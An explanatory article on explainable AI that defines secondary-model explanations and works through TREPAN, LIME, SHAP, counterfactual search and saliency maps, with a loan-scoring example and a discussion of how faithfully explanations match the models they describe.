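# Explainable AI: Secondary Models, Understandable Features and a Transparent Learning Process

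## What is explainable AI, and where do its two requirements come from?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research on making the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. Engineers, doctors, judges and regulators may want these explanations, as may someone whose loan application a bank has rejected.

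### A loan example

Suppose a lender keeps records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt), number of late payments, and whether the borrower repaid. The first three are *features*, measured or computed quantities used to make a prediction. The *model* is the formula that turns an applicant's features into a prediction, here the probability of repayment. *Training* sets the formula's adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, so that the predictions fit the past loans as closely as possible.

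Logistic regression is one of the simplest models for this job. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With invented weights, it might look like this:

s = 1 + 0.02 × (income in thousands) − 3 × (debt ratio) − 0.8 × (late payments)

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

An applicant who earns 40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has paid late twice gets s = 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 − 1.6 = −1.3, or a probability of about 21%. A lender that requires at least 50% will refuse. Anyone with a calculator can see why, and can also work out that without the two late payments s would have been 0.3 and the probability about 57%. Real credit scoring is fairly similar. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression and cites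 interpretability as a reason.

The lender could instead use a deep neural network, which passes the features through many layers of intermediate sums and may have millions of parameters. Its predictions may be somewhat better, but nobody can trace how it came to refuse a particular applicant. Such a model is called a *black box*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret. Under the second meaning, even the simple formula above would become a black box if the lender refused to publish its weights. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) points out that being a black box is also a matter of degree, since a secret model may be perfectly clear to the people who built it.

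The lender could keep the neural network and build a second model solely to explain it. One influential definition of XAI is based on this arrangement, in which a *secondary model* explains a *primary model*, provided that the features are understandable and the learning process is transparent. Here, the neural network is the primary model. The secondary model might be a short list of if-then rules, which the lender fits to the network's outputs rather than the repayment records because the aim is to reproduce what the network does, not to predict who repays. LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques, take a related approach to explaining individual outputs.

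The formula as a whole has no known author. It combines parts whose closest sources are papers on rather different subjects.

### Where the parts come from

Rudin, who argues against the practice, describes "Explainable ML" as work in which researchers create a second model, after the fact, to explain a first black box. An explanation in this sense is a separate model that should replicate most of the black box's behaviour. Rudin's example is that, according to the black box, people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. In the medical ethics paper *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) call the black box the "primary AI" and the part that generates material for an explanation the "secondary AI". That material could be a simple equation that imitates the black box for one patient and similar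 cases, or a comparable past case.

The two requirements come from the literature on what makes a model transparent, where Lipton's division of transparency into three levels has become a standard reference. The strictest level is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula is simulatable. But Lipton warns that a model's size can matter more than its type, so a linear model with enough features, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

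*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A weight of −0.8 on late payments seems to have one. Lipton is cautious even here, because weights depend on which other features are present: the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The last level, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure and not the finished model. For linear models one can prove that training converges on a unique solution, even on data nobody has yet seen. Lipton found no such guarantee for modern deep learning. (Human beings, he adds, have none of the three.)

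The requirement of understandable features is part of decomposability. Lipton says that inputs must be individually interpretable, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker. It must be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. They note that such definitions implicitly assume that the terms of an explanation need no further explanation. "Debt ratio" more or less meets that assumption, but "customer segment 14" does not, because an applicant who is told that it caused the refusal learns very little.

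But Guidotti and colleagues asked for both comprehensibility and accuracy as a proxy, and the formula lists only comprehensibility as a requirement. Accuracy is only implied by the verb "explains". This matters because a secondary model can use plain features and still be wrong about what the primary model does. The survey *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) includes both requirements, saying that a "model of the model" should be an accurate proxy in the areas of interest and understandable itself.

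The requirement of a transparent learning process is close to Lipton's algorithmic transparency, and closer still to a definition by Roscher, Bohn and colleagues in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019). They call a machine-learning approach transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the processes that extract parameters from training data and generate labels for new data. If we interpret the requirement using Lipton's examples, it would exclude most deep neural networks, which are the models people most want explained. But Roscher and colleagues treat transparency as a matter of degree and think full transparency is unrealistic. For example, a bank's engineers can describe how they trained a network, but will find it harder to motivate every setting they picked by trial and error.

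Their definition also applies its two requirements to different people. The designer must be able to describe and motivate the process, while the features must mean something to whoever receives the explanation. A lender's data scientists could meet the first requirement even if the features meant nothing to the applicant. The definition does not require the primary model to be simulatable, because a model that people could step through by hand would need no secondary model.

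### From rule traces to DARPA

People wanted machines that could explain their conclusions long before the abbreviation XAI existed. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood using hand-coded rules, and it could show which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. It needed no second model to explain its reasoning, because the rules were the reasoning. But in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha judged that early symbolic systems did not meet users' needs, partly because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and that the systems were too brittle for the complexity of the real world.

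Neural networks changed the problem because they contain no hand-written rules to display. In the 1990s researchers began to ask whether they could extract from a trained network a set of readable rules that would reproduce its outputs. Such a set of rules is a secondary model, though it was not yet called that. Roscher and colleagues cite rule extraction work from 1995 among the long-standing ways to build an understandable proxy for a more complex model. Rudin dates the field to at least the early 1990s. Sokol and Flach date it to the 1970s if expert systems like MYCIN count, and regard the recent boom as a renaissance.

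Much of that boom, and the widespread use of the name, goes back to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The agency drew up its XAI programme in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). It published its call for proposals in 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

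DARPA defined explainable AI by what it should do for such users. The systems should explain their rationale, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. A second model does not figure in the definition. It enters only through one of the programme's three strategies:

- *Deep explanation* modifies deep-learning techniques so that they learn more explainable features, or adds a component that generates explanations.
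- *Interpretable models* are techniques that learn more structured or causal models in the first place.
- *Model induction* experiments with any model as a black box and infers from its behaviour an approximate model that people can understand.

Only model induction clearly fits the formula, although the boundaries between the strategies were loose in practice. Gunning's (2017) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list a Texas A&M University team that combined deep models for prediction with shallow models for explanation, under the label "mimic learning". Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme made after-the-fact explanation mainstream, while inherently interpretable designs became something of an afterthought. If they are right, the narrow definition describes fairly well where the research effort went, but not what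 DARPA originally set out to fund.

### A dispute over words

A short decision tree for loans has two or three questions about income and late payments, and a customer can read it from top to bottom. Whether authors call such a tree explainable AI is a convenient test of how they use the terms.

Some authors treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, so for them interpretable AI is explainable AI. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, a research overview, says that methods for making systems explainable are called XAI and sometimes interpretable AI. Other authors distinguish the terms but treat interpretable AI as part of explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) reports that people use the two names interchangeably, then classes interpretable machine learning as a subset of XAI. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence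 (XAI)* (2019) also includes models that people can understand without help in the field, and sorts them by Lipton's three levels.

Rudin distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable". An interpretable model has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain, and it supplies its own explanation, while "explainable" refers to a black box with a second model attached. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a medical paper, also separates the terms and calls using them interchangeably a mistake. But those who separate the words don't agree on which is which. The Internet of Things survey ties explainability to information about a model's inner workings, while the medical paper connects understanding of those workings with interpretability.

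Those who accept the secondary model disagree about how faithful it must be. Muralidharan and colleagues reserve "explainable AI" for secondary models of high fidelity, meaning that they closely match the way the primary model arrived at its result. Afroogh and colleagues exclude completely faithful secondary models, arguing that such a model would make the primary model interpretable rather than a black box. On their account, the secondary model in XAI must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

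Sokol and Flach collected further definitions and found many of them circular, such as the statement that something is explainable when we can interpret it. They propose that explainability consists of insights that lead to understanding, which makes a person's understanding the test, rather than a property of the model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes both the model and the person. It describes two stages, in which a method generates factual information about the model's decision process and a human user then interprets it. The secondary-model definition mostly concerns the first stage. It gives researchers a fairly definite object to examine, which some other definitions don't, but it defines the field more narrowly than many people working in it would.

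### Three promises

Advocates of XAI expect it to bring trust, fairness and accountability. These are predictions about how explanations will affect people and institutions, and any of them could be wrong.

DARPA put trust first among the benefits, specifying that users should "appropriately trust" the system. Lipton asks what "trust" could mean. If it is only confidence that a model performs well, a record of accurate predictions should be enough and an explanation adds nothing. The more interesting claim is that explanations help a loan officer follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that only made the officer more comfortable would raise trust in bad models as well as good ones.

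Fairness is a reason to want explanations because accuracy scores offer little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It made no reference to ethnicity, but inferred ethnicity and sex from surnames and places of birth, and made women and ethnic minorities less likely to get an interview. An explanation might reveal such a stand-in for ethnicity or sex, but only if the secondary model picks it up and somebody recognises it.

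Accountability requires more than insight, since someone must answer for the decision and be able to correct it. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), notes that strict standards of justification for credit and loan decisions largely dictate fully transparent and easily understandable systems. This makes the lender's neural network hard to justify, with or without a secondary model. Lipton argues that if people are to contest decisions with an explanation, it must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, and there must be a natural way to challenge those propositions and change the decision if they prove false. The refused applicant, for example, would need to be able to show that the two late payments never happened and get a new decision.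 Lipton left open how anyone could establish that the explanation itself was correct and not merely appeasing.

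## How does a secondary model explain a primary model?

The most direct way to build a secondary model is to train one on the primary model's outputs. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did this with TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network. The tree is a *global surrogate*, meaning it stands in for the primary model across all inputs, whereas a local explanation covers only one prediction and nearby inputs.

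### A tree grown from the network's answers

Suppose the lender applies TREPAN to its neural network. The algorithm first runs the records of the 50,000 past borrowers through the network and labels each borrower with the network's decision. A borrower who repaid in full but whom the network would have refused gets the label "refuse".

TREPAN then adds questions to the tree one at a time, each on the branch where it could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree. If 20% of applicants reach a branch and the tree disagrees with the network on a quarter of them, the branch scores 0.05. It takes priority over a branch that half of all applicants reach with 4% disagreement, which scores 0.02.

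Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN can generate more. For a branch that holds only people with a debt ratio above 0.45 and at least one late payment, it generates more applicants who meet both conditions and gets the network's decision on each. It draws each feature separately, so some of these applicants may have combinations of values that no real applicant has. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. A question can also take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which fits more into one line of the tree. Growth stops when the cases in a branch almost certainly all get the same decision, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

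They tested this on heart-disease records, congressional votes and two DNA problems. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and TREPAN's tree 81.8%, while a tree that a standard algorithm trained on the true diagnoses was right 71.0% of the time. Training on the network's predictions could work better than training on the true diagnoses because there were only 303 patients, and the network could label as many invented ones as TREPAN needed.

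These networks were small, with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer. Craven and Shavlik judged how comprehensible the trees were by counting questions and symbols, without asking anyone to read them. At 85.7% agreement, the tree and the network disagreed on one case in seven. According to *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning*, a readable stand-in for a large model with complex behaviour will either approximate it poorly or grow so big that it is hard to interpret itself.

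### LIME: a small model for one prediction

A curved road looks straight if you only look at a few metres of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relied on much the same idea when they gave up on copying the whole primary model and approximated it around a single input. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a set of parts that can be on or off. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. For a loan application, "on" could mean the applicant's own value and "off" a typical value.
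2. Create thousands of variants by switching off random selections of parts.
3. Run every variant through the primary model and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close variants count most.

The weights in that formula are the explanation. LIME might report that the two late payments lowered this applicant's score by 0.2 and the debt ratio by 0.1.

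In mathematical form, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input to explain and f is the primary model. G is a family of models that people could in principle read, such as linear formulas or small decision trees, and g is one of them. πₓ measures closeness to x. L is the local error, or how badly g reproduces f near x, and Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a formula. The selected candidate, ξ(x), is the explanation. The search needs both terms because minimising L alone would favour formulas too elaborate to read, and minimising Ω alone would favour short formulas unrelated to the primary model.

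For linear formulas Ribeiro and colleagues define the local error as

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the variants. Here z is a variant in the form the primary model takes as input, and z′ is the same variant as a list of ones and zeros. Closeness is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly a variant's influence fades with distance. A variant at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts about 2%. Ω is a hard cap that adds no penalty for a formula with up to K features and rules out a longer one. Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the features it keeps.

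LIME's explanations can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. In one example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

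LIME uses only the primary model's outputs, but it needs many of them. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. They also point out that if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", LIME cannot explain this by selecting patches, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the primary model's output curves sharply even close to x, there may be no faithful straight-line formula to find. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe local models in general as a trade-off between the quality of the approximation, how easy it is to understand, and the size of the region where it holds. In LIME, σ largely determines the size of that region,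 and there is no theory for choosing its value.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected to such hand-picked settings and asked which explanation would follow from general rules. They considered explanations that give each feature a share of the output, and set three conditions. The shares plus a base value must equal the primary model's output. A missing feature must get no share. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, its share must not fall. Using earlier results from game theory, they showed that only one set of shares meets all three conditions. Lloyd Shapley had introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features as the players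 and the prediction as the proceeds.

A loan score based on two features, income and debt, illustrates the calculation. The average score is 0.50. It falls to 0.40 when only the applicant's income is known, to 0.35 when only the debt is known, and to 0.10 when both are known. The calculation finds how much of the 0.40 drop from 0.50 to 0.10 is due to income.

It depends on which feature comes first. If income comes first, it takes the score from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10, and debt accounts for the remaining −0.30. If debt comes first, it accounts for −0.15, and income then takes the score from 0.35 to 0.10, a change of −0.25. Shapley's solution is to average over both orders:

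- income: (−0.10 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.175
- debt: (−0.30 − 0.15) / 2 = −0.225

The two shares add up to −0.40, as they should. For any number of features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the share of feature i, F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The bars count the members of a set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the difference that i makes when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it equals 1/2 both times, which gives the average above.

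Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features have more than a million, so software usually tests only a sample. Like LIME, Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* switches features on and off, queries the primary model and fits a weighted linear formula, but it takes the weights from Shapley's theory. Combinations with very few or nearly all features get the most weight. With four features, for instance, a combination of one or three gets twice the weight of a combination of two.

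In the loan example, the fitted formula would be

score = 0.50 − 0.175 × (income known) − 0.225 × (debt known)

where "known" is 1 or 0. With both known it gives 0.10, exactly right. But with only income known it gives 0.325, and the real figure was 0.40. The formula has no way to express that low income and high debt do more damage together than separately, so it splits the extra damage evenly between them. The shares always add up for the applicant in question, and this can make the explanation look more complete than it is.

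### What "unknown" means

The scores of 0.40 and 0.35 are for cases where a feature is missing, but a neural network with an input for debt can't run with that input blank. Lundberg and Lee define the score in such cases as an expected value, an average over the values that the missing feature might take. In practice these values usually come from *background data*, a sample of other people's records. To get 0.40, the software keeps the applicant's income, inserts the debt of one past borrower after another, and averages the resulting scores. The base value of 0.50 is the average score when every value comes from the background data.

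*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways to fill in a missing feature value. The simplest is to take it from a single reference record, often all zeros, but the result can be arbitrary. In one example, a model uses height, weight and gender, and gender's share for the same model and person is either 0 or −10, depending only on which gender is coded as zero. Averages over many records are more common and come in two main versions. *Marginal* Shapley values take the missing debt from any borrower, while *conditional* Shapley values use only debts that are plausible for someone with the applicant's income.

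*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example where marginal and conditional values disagree. A removals firm uses a model that recommends every man and no woman. The model has data on applicants' lifting ability but ignores it. Since 90% of applicants are men, the average score is 0.9. A man who lifts well scores 1, so the difference to explain is 0.1. Marginal values attribute all of it to being male. Conditional values attribute 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals his gender. A reader of the conditional explanation would wrongly think the model bases its recommendations partly on lifting ability.

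Conditional values are still useful. Chen and colleagues point out that spreading credit over related features can expose a model that relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic. Marginal values describe the formula the model computes, which makes them better for finding faults in it, but calculating them involves running the model on data that describes unrealistic people.

The choice of background also matters, even for a model as simple as the lender's logistic regression. Its total s included 0.02 × (income in thousands). Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a linear formula with marginal values, a feature's share equals its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the background average. An applicant who earns 40,000 gets an income share of −0.2 if the background borrowers earn 50,000 on average, and +0.1 if they earn 35,000. The same income counts against the applicant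 in one explanation and in favour in the other, and both are correct. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a simpler example, a model that adds up four inputs. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a background of zeros, each share equals its input. Against 100 random records with values between 0 and 10, all four shares are negative, from −3.85 to −0.93, because the base value rises to 20.36 while the total stays at 10.

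Merrick and Taly therefore want whoever asks for the explanation to choose the background deliberately. They trained a model on data from Lending Club, an American loan company, and examined a high-income borrower the model would have rejected. When this borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a share of 0.00, as if they had played no part in the rejection. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, their shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 of a predicted default risk of 0.28. The number of recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons. A rejected borrower presumably wants the second one.

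Even with a fixed policy on background data, the particular sample can change the result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and the same people, drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time. For one German loan applicant, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. This applicant was not typical. With neural networks, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs on the German data, but on a larger credit dataset two runs disagreed about it 42.9% of the time. Summarising the background by clustering made the runs agree much better, but applicants were then compared with clusters instead of actual borrowers.

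Shapley values come with a proof that only one division of credit is correct. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, think the variety of versions makes this proof meaningless. In their diabetes example, conditional values gave credit to seven features that the model did not use. Chen and colleagues reply that each version obeys Shapley's rules for its own scores v(S), and that every explanation method has to deal with related features somehow. Both points seem right. The proof settles how to divide the scores, but people still have to choose how to define them.

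### Counterfactuals: searching for a different answer

The refused applicant may not care about each feature's share of the output. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that Shapley values give little guidance on the direction in which each feature should change. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which give this guidance by identifying values that would have produced a different output, with everything else unchanged. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

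Many changes would alter the decision, so the method looks for a small one. Unlike training, the search leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the real applicant and x′ an altered one. f is the primary model, y′ is the output wanted, such as a repayment probability of 50%, and d is the distance between the two applicants. λ sets how much it matters to hit the target. The search raises λ step by step until x′ comes close enough to y′.

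The answer depends on how d compares changes in different features, such as 10,000 more in income and one late payment fewer. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance between a person's value and the median, so that a change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. They then add up the results. Adding plain differences rather than squares also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, and such answers are easier to explain.

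The lender's simple formula can stand in for the network here, because anyone can check the sums. The applicant with an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments had s = −1.3 and needed 0. Suppose the typical deviations are 20,000 for income, 0.1 for the debt ratio and 1 for late payments. Three changes to a single feature would be enough:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| No late payments instead of two | 2.0 |
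| Income of 105,000 instead of 40,000 | 3.25 |
| Debt ratio of 0.07 instead of 0.5 | 4.3 |

The nearest counterfactual removes the late payments. That is useful if the records are wrong and the applicant wants to challenge them, but nobody can go back and pay on time. If the search may not touch the past, it returns the income of 105,000. Without the division by typical deviations, and with income counted in thousands, the debt ratio would win, simply because ratios are small numbers. (In real data the median absolute deviation can also be zero, for instance if most borrowers have never paid late, and then the formula breaks down.)

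Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. They searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search produced impossible earlier grade averages, such as 8.4 and −1.6. It also set race to values such as 0.3 until they forced it to be 0 or 1. With the weighted distance, earlier grades stayed the same for all five students, and only the exam score and, for some students, race changed.

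A counterfactual accurately shows what the primary model does at x′, because it comes from running the model there, but it gives the applicant little information about other inputs. One remedy is to offer several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random points and keep the different solutions. DiCE, a method described in *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning*, rewards solutions for being unlike each other. Both approaches still assume that features change independently, although someone whose income rises to 105,000 would probably have a different debt ratio as well.

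### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the areas that counted towards a classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes one from gradients, which measure how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if a pixel changed slightly. This requires access to the network's internal calculations. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) produces a similar map without that access, by covering one part of the picture at a time and recording how the output changes. A gradient describes only tiny changes, so a later method called Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real one. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this method does not work for models without well-defined gradients, such as collections of decision trees. Searching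 for the nearest counterfactual works badly on images, because people can often barely see the smallest change that alters the classification.

### Which of these are secondary models?

TREPAN fits the definition best because it trains a readable secondary model to imitate the primary model. LIME also fits, although it trains a new model for each prediction rather than one for the primary model as a whole.

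SHAP is a borderline case of a secondary model. Lundberg and Lee regard any explanation of a prediction as a model, which they call an "explanation model", and Kernel SHAP fits a linear formula by regression. But with few features, one can calculate the same shares from Shapley's formula without any fitting, and for a linear primary model they follow directly from its weights. Some versions train a second neural network to estimate the conditional scores, which Chen and colleagues consider one of the more promising approaches. That network is certainly a secondary model, but it is as opaque as the primary model and only supplies numbers for the calculation.

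Counterfactual searches and saliency maps don't involve training a model. They count as secondary models only if the term includes anything that generates material for an explanation, which is roughly how Muralidharan and colleagues use "secondary AI". On a narrower reading, the definition excludes two of the best-known families of methods in explainable AI.

| Method | Access it needs | What it returns | Question it answers | Trains a secondary model? |
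|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Outputs for many real and invented inputs, plus the training data | A decision tree for the whole model | How does the model decide in general? | Yes |
| LIME | Outputs for thousands of variants of one input | A short list of weighted features | What matters to the model near this case? | Yes, one per prediction |
| SHAP | Outputs and background data; faster versions also use the model's internals | A share for each feature, adding up to the gap from the base value | Why does this output differ from the average for the background? | Depends on the version |
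| Counterfactual search | Outputs; gradients make the search faster | One or more altered inputs | What would have changed the decision? | No |
| Saliency map | Gradients, or outputs for partly covered images | A map of the important areas | Which parts of the image counted? | No |

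## How closely does the explanation match the model?

*Fidelity*, also called faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the primary model does. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, divide it into three criteria. An explanation should include only features that influence the output, leave out only features that don't, and cover the model's whole rationale.

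"What the primary model does" can refer to its outputs or to the calculation behind them, and a surrogate can get the outputs right but the calculation wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never uses it. Rudin thinks this may well have happened with ProPublica's model.

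### What 90% agreement leaves out

For a surrogate that makes its own decisions, such as a tree, the simplest measure is the share of cases where it agrees with the primary model:

fidelity = (cases where g(x) = f(x)) / (all cases)

Here f is the primary model and g is the surrogate. Craven and Shavlik measured TREPAN's trees this way. Rudin points out that a surrogate that scores 90% is wrong 10% of the time. She argues that if users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them, or the black box either.

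Suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants and a tree with 90% fidelity. For 1,000 of them, the tree gives reasons for a decision that the network did not make. The lender can find these cases by running both models on every application, but an applicant who sees only the tree cannot. The lender's check would still miss any applicants among the other 9,000 whom both models refuse for different reasons, so at most 90% of the tree's explanations can be right.

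The average also doesn't show where the errors fall. If the network refuses 1,000 of the 10,000, a tree that approves everyone has 90% fidelity but is wrong about every refusal. If only half of the 1,000 disagreements concern refused applicants, the tree is still wrong about half of the people most likely to want an explanation. The errors could also fall mostly on one social group.

### Deletion tests and known answers

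A saliency map or a ranking of features makes no decisions that can be compared with the model's. Researchers can instead delete the features that the explanation ranks highest, for example by replacing them with average values, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. But a photograph full of grey squares is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the network may fail for that reason alone. A test called ROAR (Remove and Retrain) avoids this problem by training a new model on the reduced data, but the result then partly describes a different model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) add in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanations when they have no access to the underlying model and so can't retrain it.

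Another approach is to invent the data, so that the right answer is known in advance. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) did this for tables of numbers like the lender's. Each of three invented datasets had 5,000 records and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The outcome followed a linear formula in the first dataset, a mixture of curves and products in the second, and mainly products of features in the third. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five attribution methods. One was the new AGOP-IxG method, which filters out directions in which the network's output rarely varies. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the features and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

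| Method | Linear | Curves and products | Mainly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Katakam's own method scored best on this measure but not on all of them. LIME was better at identifying the five features that mattered in the linear data (91.5% against 89.5%), and SHAP was slightly better on the second dataset. LIME does well on linear relationships and badly on others. On the two nonlinear datasets, it gave over 60% of its total attribution to features with no effect on the outcome, while SHAP gave them 41% and 50%.

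These "right answers" come from the formula that generated the data, though, not from the network. The networks fitted their training data perfectly even though Katakam had added random noise to the outcomes, so they had probably learned to use some of the irrelevant features. An explanation that correctly showed this would have scored lower. Katakam reduces the problem by scoring only cases that the network classified correctly.

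On real data the order changed. Katakam ran ROAR on census records and credit card defaults, removing up to half of the features. The census results, converted to average accuracy over the removals, ranged from 78.8% with Integrated Gradients' ranking to 80.1% with AGOP-IxG's. Accuracy started at 81.5% and a larger fall is better, so AGOP-IxG came last. On the credit card data LIME came first and input × gradient last, again with small gaps. All the falls were modest, presumably because the remaining features could largely replace the missing ones. ROAR also needs one ranking for the whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation for a particular applicant was right.

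### Saliency maps from a scrambled network

An explanation of a network ought to change if someone replaces everything the network has learned with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomising the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and comparing the saliency maps before and after.

Randomising the network's layers changed the maps made from plain gradients and those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was randomised. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised,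 but the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, soon bore no relation to the originals.

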